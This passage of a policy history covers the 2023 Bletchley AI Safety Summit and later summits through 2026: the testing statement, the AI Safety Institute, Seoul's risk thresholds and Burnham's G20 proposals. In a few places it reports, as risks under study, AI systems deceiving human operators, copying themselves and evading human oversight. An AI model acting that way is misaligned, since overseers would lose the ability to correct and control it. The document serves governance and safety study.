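The leaders' session produced the day's most debated document, *Safety Testing* (2023), which the UK government issued as chair of the summit. It lists ten countries as participants: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It also lists the European Union and ten companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Guterres took part in the day's talks, but the document does not list the UN.

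Early accounts differ on the number of companies. The law firm Pinsent Masons' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit* lists nine, without xAI, while Science in Parliament's *The UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), a collection of comments by Oxford researchers, gives eight. Ciaran Martin, writing for the Blavatnik School of Government, described the deal as one between a "western subset" of governments and American Big Tech, and said it lacked detail. Three of the governments were Asian and one company, Mistral, was French, but the other nine companies were American or American-owned.

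The participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models. They accepted that new models should undergo rigorous risk assessment both before and after release. They agreed that developers are responsible for devising and carrying out safety tests, being transparent, and finding technical ways to reduce risks and fix vulnerabilities. Companies and individuals who deploy or use a system are responsible for using it safely, and governments are responsible for the overall framework in their own countries, including standards.

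The governments recognised an "increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" on frontier models developed within their borders. A government could fulfil this role without running the evaluations itself or choosing who does. The governments said the tests should cover dangers to national security, public safety and society, and should follow local law and, where possible, international standards.

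The rule also assigns the main task to the developer's home country. Given where the ten companies were based, the United States would oversee the testing of most of the models that people in the other nine countries used. The statement partly allows for this by preserving governments' existing powers to protect their citizens from models deployed in their countries. Governments also plan to share test results with the countries where a model is deployed, when they can do so "safely, securely and appropriately".

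In the remaining passages on governments, they "plan", depending on their circumstances, to invest in public testing capability and safety research. They also plan to exchange staff, develop best practices, collaborate on research, work towards shared testing methods and develop common standards "in due course". Participants would look to help developing countries build their own testing capability, as appropriate.

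The text does not oblige a company to hand over a model or to wait for test results before releasing it. It sets no penalty for refusing and no rule for what happens when a model does badly. Sunak nevertheless called it a "historic agreement" in the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*. Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a British think tank, described it in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* as an agreement for developers to submit their models to testing. The British government hoped this would follow, but the companies did not promise it in the statement.

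Felipe Thomaz, who teaches marketing at Oxford, misread the text in the same way but made the opposite complaint. He told Science in Parliament that the governments had required official approval before release, and that this would protect the largest companies from smaller competitors. The text contains no such requirement, and Kak's concern about market power does not depend on one. She praised the commitments to test before release, but warned of "further entrenching the dominance of a handful of private actors".

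Some governments in the room wanted more. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, said that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability". Von der Leyen set out four requirements for credible governance: independent scientists, accepted testing procedures, an investigation of every significant incident, and a system of alerts from trusted sources. The testing statement contributes to the first two but does not cover incidents or alerts. According to Bracknell News, Sunak thought "binding requirements" would probably be needed, but not yet.

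### The UK AI Safety Institute

The only dated promise in the testing statement was Britain's: its new AI Safety Institute would build an evaluation process in time to assess the next generation of models, including those due for release in 2024. Sunak launched the institute on 2 November. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* confirmed that Ian Hogarth would stay on as chair and that the institute would also test open-source models. Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, reported that the institute took over the Frontier AI Taskforce's safety research and evaluations, while the technology department kept the taskforce's work on finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening British capabilities.

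Donelan presented the institute's founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), to Parliament that month. The institute would evaluate advanced systems, carry out basic safety research and pass information between governments, companies, academics and the public. Its first evaluations would probably cover four areas:

- capabilities that could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon;
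- effects on society, such as bias, manipulation and damage to democracy;
- the strength of a system's safeguards and security, including attempts to break them;
- abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving human operators or making copies of itself.

The paper said the institute was not a regulator, would not declare any system "safe" and would not be responsible for release decisions. It accepted that tests might miss some of what a model can do, and that there might be fundamental limits to how well evaluations can assess risk. It still argued for a state body because companies' tests had no common standard, outsiders could not verify the results, and only governments had the secret knowledge needed to test for some threats to national security.

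The institute therefore depended on companies to give it access to their models. In his closing speech Sunak welcomed their agreement to "deepen the privileged access" that Britain already had, but the government did not publish the terms that day. He was more specific about computing power. The institute would have priority access to new supercomputers in Bristol and Cambridge, part of a £300 million programme that the government expected to increase Britain's public AI computing capacity thirtyfold.

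Britain also announced partnerships with the planned American institute and with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and executives from Amazon, Inflection, Meta and Microsoft welcomed the launch of Britain's institute. The German government was less enthusiastic, saying it was "interestedly taking notice" of the institute. France did not mention it in its published statement and promised to mobilise existing French and European testing bodies.

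Alex Connock of Oxford's Saïd Business School told Science in Parliament that people could increasingly adapt and run large language models on a laptop, and that countries absent from the summit might want unregulated models of their own. No partnership would solve these problems. The institute could test an open model before its developer released it, but could not control what users did to it afterwards.

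### The State of the Science report

The chair's second statement of the day had much wider support. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) records that the countries at Bletchley agreed to support an independent international report on frontier AI. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, to chair it. A group of leading academics would write the report, and a panel of representatives from the participating countries would advise them. The UK institute would house the secretariat.

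The writers were to summarise existing research and identify priorities for further work, without producing new findings or recommending policies. They had to publish before the next summit, about six months away.

Sunak again named the UN's climate panel as the model for the report. Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told *Science in Parliament* that the report could play a similar role if its authors worked faster than the climate panel does, and he thought Bengio understood this. Speed was a reasonable condition because the summit's definition of frontier AI shifted with every new model, while a climate assessment can take years without its subject changing much. The full report appeared in January 2025 as the International AI Safety Report, according to *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), a notice from Mila, the Quebec research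 institute that Bengio founded.

The statement lists 29 countries and the EU as represented at the summit. China is among them, although it had no part in the testing statement published the same day.

### Where was Wu Zhaohui?

Journalists noticed China's absence from the public events on the second day. In an early report carried by Rappler, Reuters said China was "not present on Thursday". At the closing news conference, a reporter asked Sunak why he had excluded China. He did not answer directly, but said he had achieved what he wanted, with China engaged in the process.

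The next day China's science ministry told Reuters that Wu, its vice minister, had in fact attended a ministerial meeting on 2 November. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023) adds that Britain had left China off its list of "like-minded" participants, and that Wu did not appear in the official handshakes or the group photograph. A British spokesperson would not comment on individual countries. The Chinese ministry referred questions about the arrangements to the British organisers and declined to say why China had not joined the agreement on testing.

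Dowden had offered a partial explanation on the first day, telling Bloomberg TV that some sessions were for "like-minded countries working together" and that it might not be appropriate for China to join them. Reuters suggested diplomatic protocol as another possible reason, since Wu was junior to the others in the senior meeting.

Later accounts differ on which meeting Wu joined. In *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), Wendy Hall and Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, placed him at the "closed-door government leaders' meetings". The South China Morning Post reported that Chinese officials attended both days but were not invited to one meeting on safety and security risks. According to *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the organisers of the 2024 Seoul summit kept to the Bletchley invitation list, with China invited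 only to the ministerial meeting.

China did not join the testing statement, Wu was missing from the photograph, and his own ministry placed him in a ministerial meeting that day. He probably sat with the ministers while Sunak met the smaller group, but this is an inference. It fits the ministry's wording, the CSIS account and the Korean description of a ministers' meeting that continued on the second day. Hall and Ray's phrase is evidence against this only if "leaders' meetings" meant Sunak's sessions in particular. None of these sources identifies the room he was in.

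### Sunak's closing speech

In his closing speech, published by the UK government, Sunak said the summit's achievements would "tip the balance in favour of humanity". He claimed four. Countries now had a shared understanding of the risks, set out in the Bletchley Declaration. They had agreed to an expert report to keep that understanding up to date. Like-minded governments and companies would test new models together before release. Bletchley would be the first in a series of summits, with South Korea and France hosting next.

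Sunak overstated parts of this. He said every nation represented at the summit had signed the Declaration, but his government's statement on the expert report lists Mexico as represented, and Mexico was not among the 28 countries that had joined. He also said that until then only the developers had tested new models for safety, but according to the institute's founding paper, a small number of private organisations also evaluated the leading systems, although most evaluations took place inside the companies. His claim about future summits was sound, although South Korea had so far agreed only to co-host a "mini virtual summit".

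### The conversation with Elon Musk

Sunak then returned to London to interview Elon Musk at Lancaster House, a government mansion, before an audience of business leaders. The conversation lasted about 50 minutes, according to LBC's *Sunak branded 'out of touch' for saying people should give up pay* (2023). No broadcaster carried it live or filmed it independently, The Irish News (2023) reported. Hours earlier, Musk had posted a cartoon mocking leaders who claimed at the summit to take AI risks seriously. *Elon Musk Tells Rishi Sunak AI Will Eliminate the Need for Jobs* (Henshall, 2023) reports that in the evening Musk thanked Sunak for holding the summit and predicted that it would "go down in history as being very important".

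Musk expected AI to become smarter than the smartest human and eventually to do everything. "There will come a point where no job is needed," he said, though people could still work for personal satisfaction. Sunak was uncomfortable with this and replied that work gives people purpose.

Musk worried that humanoid robots, which could follow a person anywhere, might one day receive a software update that made them less friendly, and he wanted them to have an off switch. According to The Independent, Sunak said participants at Bletchley had also discussed off switches. The scientists' summary from the first day confirms this. Musk accepted that regulation would be annoying but said that "having a referee is a good thing" (Fortune, 2023). He told Sunak that inviting China had been essential.

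Several attendees thought the interview reflected badly on the summit. Margetts hoped history would not count it as part of the event. She was uncomfortable with a national leader questioning a technology mogul "and not the other way around", and thought Musk poorly equipped to say how frontier AI would affect society. Martin called the decision to hold the interview "silly". Schaake, in *UK AI Safety Summit brings government leaders and AI experts together*, compared Sunak to a "proud student", but thought it might be good that Musk had brought up jobs. The three roundtable summaries from that day discuss skills but do not mention job losses.

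Gill judged the summit a success overall but was troubled by how much Sunak left unchallenged, including Musk's prediction that AI would replace human friendship. Musk had a commercial interest in AI. His company xAI was one of the ten companies in the testing statement, and it released its chatbot Grok soon after the summit.

Margetts had some reason to treat the two events as separate, because Sunak had already closed the summit when he met Musk. Michael Frank, in CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, called the conversation "ostensibly a distinct event" but also a "representative conclusion", because, like the summit, it put long-term risks first and caused controversy.

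## The Chair's Summary and the summits that followed, November 2023 to December 2026

On 2 November the British government also published the Chair's Summary, its own account of the whole summit. No other participant signed it, so it does not bind the countries or companies whose agreement it describes. The government promised only that Britain would act on the summit's conclusions. Unlike the roundtable summaries, the Chair's Summary also includes "a number of points that are a priority for the UK itself".

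The Chair's Summary gives more attention to present harms than Britain's scope for the summit did. The officials wrote that participants wanted governments to tackle these harms with the same energy and urgency as frontier risks, and that some raised the danger of monopolies. They also announced an £80 million programme for responsible AI in Africa, which Britain would fund with Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and others.

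The officials recorded that participants had pushed all frontier developers to publish and improve their safety policies. Seven companies had published theirs on 27 October: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Mistral and xAI, which joined the testing statement a few days later, were not among them.

### Eight ideas for later meetings

The part of the summary with most bearing on later summits is a list of "more ambitious policies" for future sessions:

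1. Multiple participants thought that governments would eventually have to put voluntary commitments on a legal or regulatory footing. Participants agreed on the need for common international safety standards that scientists can measure.
2. In some circumstances governments might presume that a model is dangerous until someone proves it safe. They could apply this rule to the models of 2023, or only to models that reach certain capability thresholds, which would then serve as "gates" before deployment.
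3. Governments could test models early in training, as well as before and after release. Participants also discussed tools for forecasting a model's capabilities before its developer trains it.
4. Governments could limit how often a system may "fail or surprise", using measurements that others can observe and reproduce.
5. Safety testing should also cover deployment, because some risks depend on where people use a model. AI in critical infrastructure, for example, should have an infallible off-switch.
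6. Open-source models might pose particular risks, but might also help innovation and transparency, including in safety techniques.
7. Several attendees wanted action to stop people using models to interfere with elections in the near future.
8. The benefits of AI should reach as many people as possible, with protection from its harms.

The officials recorded agreement only on the need for common standards. They presented most other items as suggestions or debates, and they listed open models, elections and equity as subjects without proposing rules for them.

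Requiring proof of safety before deployment would have changed the most. Models would be presumed dangerous, so a company could no longer release one while governments were still testing it and would have to wait for good enough results. The scientists at Angela McLean's table had asked for something similar the day before. But such a rule needs a test that can establish safety, and Britain's own institute would not declare any system safe. The limit on failures is more modest, since regulators would only have to count errors and compare them with an agreed rate. It would still be hard to estimate in advance how often rare disasters would happen.

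### Where the summary departs from the other documents

The Chair's Summary says at the start that a number of countries and the companies had "agreed to state-led testing of the next generation of models" before release. The UK government's testing statement of the same day is weaker. In it, the participants recognised the importance of working together on testing, and the governments described their plans.

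The summary is also inconsistent on this point. In a later passage, the companies agree to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of their next models, which a private evaluator could carry out. On the web page introducing the testing statement, the UK government wrote that "the countries and industry leaders represented at Bletchley Park" had agreed to collaborate on testing. That description would include China, which took no part in the agreement.

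Of these texts, only the testing statement names the participants, so it is the best evidence of what they accepted, though they may have promised more in private. In the summary, Britain welcomed companies' commitments to let its institute test models before deployment, but did not say which companies or on what terms.

The eight ideas left to future hosts also omit the possible pause in frontier development that Josephine Teo's table on loss of control had raised. The pause was the most restrictive idea recorded on the first day. The date of Teo's session does not explain the omission, because the officials drew the list from discussions "across the Summit", and they named loss of control among the most pressing risks. They may have left the pause out because it was tentative, but they included other ideas that they described only as suggestions. A gate before deployment is a weaker measure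 than a pause, because a developer could keep training larger models without deploying them.

### Judgements at the time

Ciaran Martin, the former British cybersecurity chief, gave a broadly favourable assessment for the Blavatnik School of Government. He thought it "really matters" that a working global policy community now existed, with broad support and further meetings planned in South Korea and France. His main reservation was that its members did not agree on what the problem was.

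The Oxford Scientist's *The UK AI Safety Summit brings consensus on risks* was more critical. It complained that concrete action was still lacking even though people had known about AI's harms for decades.

The two assessments differ on what Bletchley settled. The Declaration supports the magazine's view that there was a consensus, at least on paper, but Martin heard the arguments in the rooms, and the disputes over present and future harms support his view. The magazine was right about action, since nothing agreed at Bletchley obliged companies to act. Martin's favourable judgement depended more on what came next, because a policy community would be of little use if it stopped meeting or changed the subject.

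### Seoul, May 2024

Donelan had announced on 1 November that South Korea would host the next summit in six months and France another in a year. The Chair's Summary describes this plan in two ways. Its introduction mentions forthcoming "AI Safety Summits" in both countries, while its final section describes a "mini virtual summit" that South Korea would co-host, followed by an in-person summit in France.

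The Seoul meeting of 21 and 22 May 2024 was bigger than the second version suggested. According to China Daily, leaders met by video on the first day and ministers met in person on the second. Britain co-chaired both sessions. The official title, the AI Seoul Summit, omitted the word "safety", and the agenda gave innovation and inclusivity equal standing with safety. According to the programme, the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the organisers planned to ask a few participants how they were fulfilling their Bletchley commitments, and set aside time for energy use, jobs, misinformation and bias. Britain had kept most of these topics outside the scope of the first summit.

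The ten countries and the EU that had joined the testing statement also adopted the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). They supported new and existing AI safety institutes and promised to encourage networks between them, much as Yi Zeng had proposed at Bletchley.

Ministers from a larger group, 27 countries and the EU, signed a statement agreeing to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, levels of capability that would be too dangerous without safeguards. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* gives two examples: a model that could help someone acquire or use chemical or biological weapons, and one that could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself. This developed the Bletchley idea of capability thresholds, although the ministers did not say that a model above a threshold must stay unreleased.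 They wanted proposals ready for discussion before the French summit.

China sent officials, academics and companies to Seoul and joined the safety discussions, but it did not sign the ministerial statement. Brazil and Ireland, which had also joined the Bletchley Declaration, did not sign either, while Mexico and New Zealand were new signatories. The Seoul statement described the risks in more detail than the Bletchley Declaration had, but it lacked the support of one of the two leading AI powers.

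A Chinese company, Zhipu.ai, did join the other main agreement, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The 16 AI companies that signed up also included the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. The companies promised to publish frameworks for measuring the risks of their frontier models. In the extreme case, the UK government announced, they would "not develop or deploy" a model if they could not sufficiently mitigate its risks. This promise revived part of the idea of a pause in voluntary form, but each company would decide for itself when it had to stop development. More organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

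### Paris, New Delhi and Geneva

France held its summit, the AI Action Summit, on 10 and 11 February 2025, fifteen months after Bletchley instead of twelve. It was much larger than Bletchley, with participants from more than 100 countries. In the final statement, published by the Prime Minister of Canada among others, participants gave priority to the public interest, sustainable development and narrowing digital divides. The statement does not include the shared risk thresholds that ministers had promised in Seoul.

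More than 60 governments, including China and the EU, signed the declaration, but Britain and the United States refused, according to Semafor's *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025). In Seoul, Britain and the United States had signed the ministers' statement, while China had not. BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported that Britain cited national security and global governance. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, gives a fuller version of the British explanation. The government thought the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough on harder security questions.

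JD Vance, the American vice president, told the summit, "I am not here to talk about AI safety," and warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. Many observers suspected that the American government also disliked the statement's language on diversity and inclusivity.

Britain's stated reasons were close to the original Bletchley agenda, which had centred on security risks. But Britain refused to sign alongside a government that rejected the subject of safety altogether, which made its own objection harder to distinguish from that government's. RUSI reported that several other countries from the Bletchley process also declined to sign, and that the AI safety community had expected the hosts to respect the process even if priorities changed. Martin's policy community had kept meeting, as he hoped, but its members now disagreed about the purpose of the meetings.

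India hosted the fourth summit, again renamed, as the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. Narendra Modi and the Brazilian president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, attended a session at which Switzerland's president, Guy Parmelin, announced that Geneva would host the next summit. The United Arab Emirates is due to host in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026).

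The Geneva AI Summit is planned for 21 and 22 June 2027, with the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), by the Swiss communications office BAKOM, calls it the fifth summit in the series, counting Bletchley as the first. The government's delegate for the summit is Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN until 2025. The summit's two priorities are trustworthy and safe use, and prosperity. The preparatory events are open to civil society, whereas in 2023 campaigners struggled even to find out who was invited.

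### Access before release

*On the UK Summit*, a commentary from the time, quotes a progress report in which Ian Hogarth's taskforce expected a handful of companies to finish training significantly more capable models in the first half of 2024. The institute therefore had only a few months to arrange access for the promised testing.

In late April 2024 Politico reported that three of the four major developers that had agreed to pre-release testing had not yet provided it. Computer Weekly repeated the finding in *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* and asked the technology department when it would seek mandatory commitments. The department answered that the agreements in Seoul, which were also voluntary, "speak for themselves".

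Access improved later that year. The British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before the companies released them. The tests showed that the arrangement could work when a developer cooperated, but the government still had no general right to see a model before its release.

At the end of November 2026, it was still unclear whether the companies had agreed in 2023 to state-led testing in the way the Chair's Summary described. Andy Burnham, by then Prime Minister, appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs, and his office announced that he was asking AI companies to be transparent and "offering" them independent evaluation by the British institute (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He would have had less need to ask if the companies had already agreed to such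 testing.

Liam Byrne, an MP whose committee had just published a report on AI safety, pressed Burnham on whether the companies would cooperate. Byrne said Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that he had spoken directly to the leading laboratories, and that some people there were worried and wanted governments to intervene. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the exchange.

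### The institutes and the scientific report

The British and American institutes announced around the summit both survived changes of government, but neither kept the word "safety" in its name. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, days after the Paris summit. In June the Trump administration turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

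The British institute remains influential. Burnham told MPs that Sunak deserved credit for creating it and called it "a global asset". On 29 November 2026 the institute had written to warn Burnham that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it said it was highly uncertain about this. It also told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

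The scientific report has come closest to what the participants promised at Bletchley. Yoshua Bengio's group published an interim version before the Seoul summit, as the timetable required, and the full report before the Paris summit. The Seoul programme lists representatives of 30 countries, the EU and the UN as taking part, and governments there resolved to support further editions. A second edition appeared in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. Governments had less to do for the report than for testing, since they only had to nominate experts and read the results.

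### A compact through the G20

Britain wants to bring governments together again, this time through the G20, whose presidency it holds in 2027. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" for a single set of global principles and standards on frontier AI. A few hours earlier, President Trump had told the assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in what he calls "super intelligence" (Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*).

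Burnham gave more detail on 30 November. He wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety with four guardrails. People must be able to control AI systems, notice when something goes wrong and step in. Developers must tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks, possibly from inside the laboratories. AI must serve the public good and be kept from people who would misuse it.

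Ursula von der Leyen had asked for incident reporting, among other things, at Bletchley, but the testing statement did not include it. Independent checks would build on the testing pledge. The British institute is to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where the United States will hand over the presidency. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, which recalls Sunak's wish to make Britain the home of AI safety. King Charles has also been bringing people together to work on the subject.

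Burnham's plan postpones the first idea on the Bletchley list, which was to give voluntary commitments a legal footing. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government would seek common safeguards abroad before introducing dedicated AI legislation at home, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight. Rules shared with other countries would reach developers based outside Britain, but waiting for other governments to agree could delay British law.

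In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, written for Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on guardrails against loss of control, but needs the support of the United States and China. Burnham seems to be looking for common ground with Washington, and told MPs that he had taken the word "guardrails" from Trump. In 2023 Britain could leave China out of the session on testing and still publish a statement, but the G20 includes both China and the United States and normally decides by consensus.
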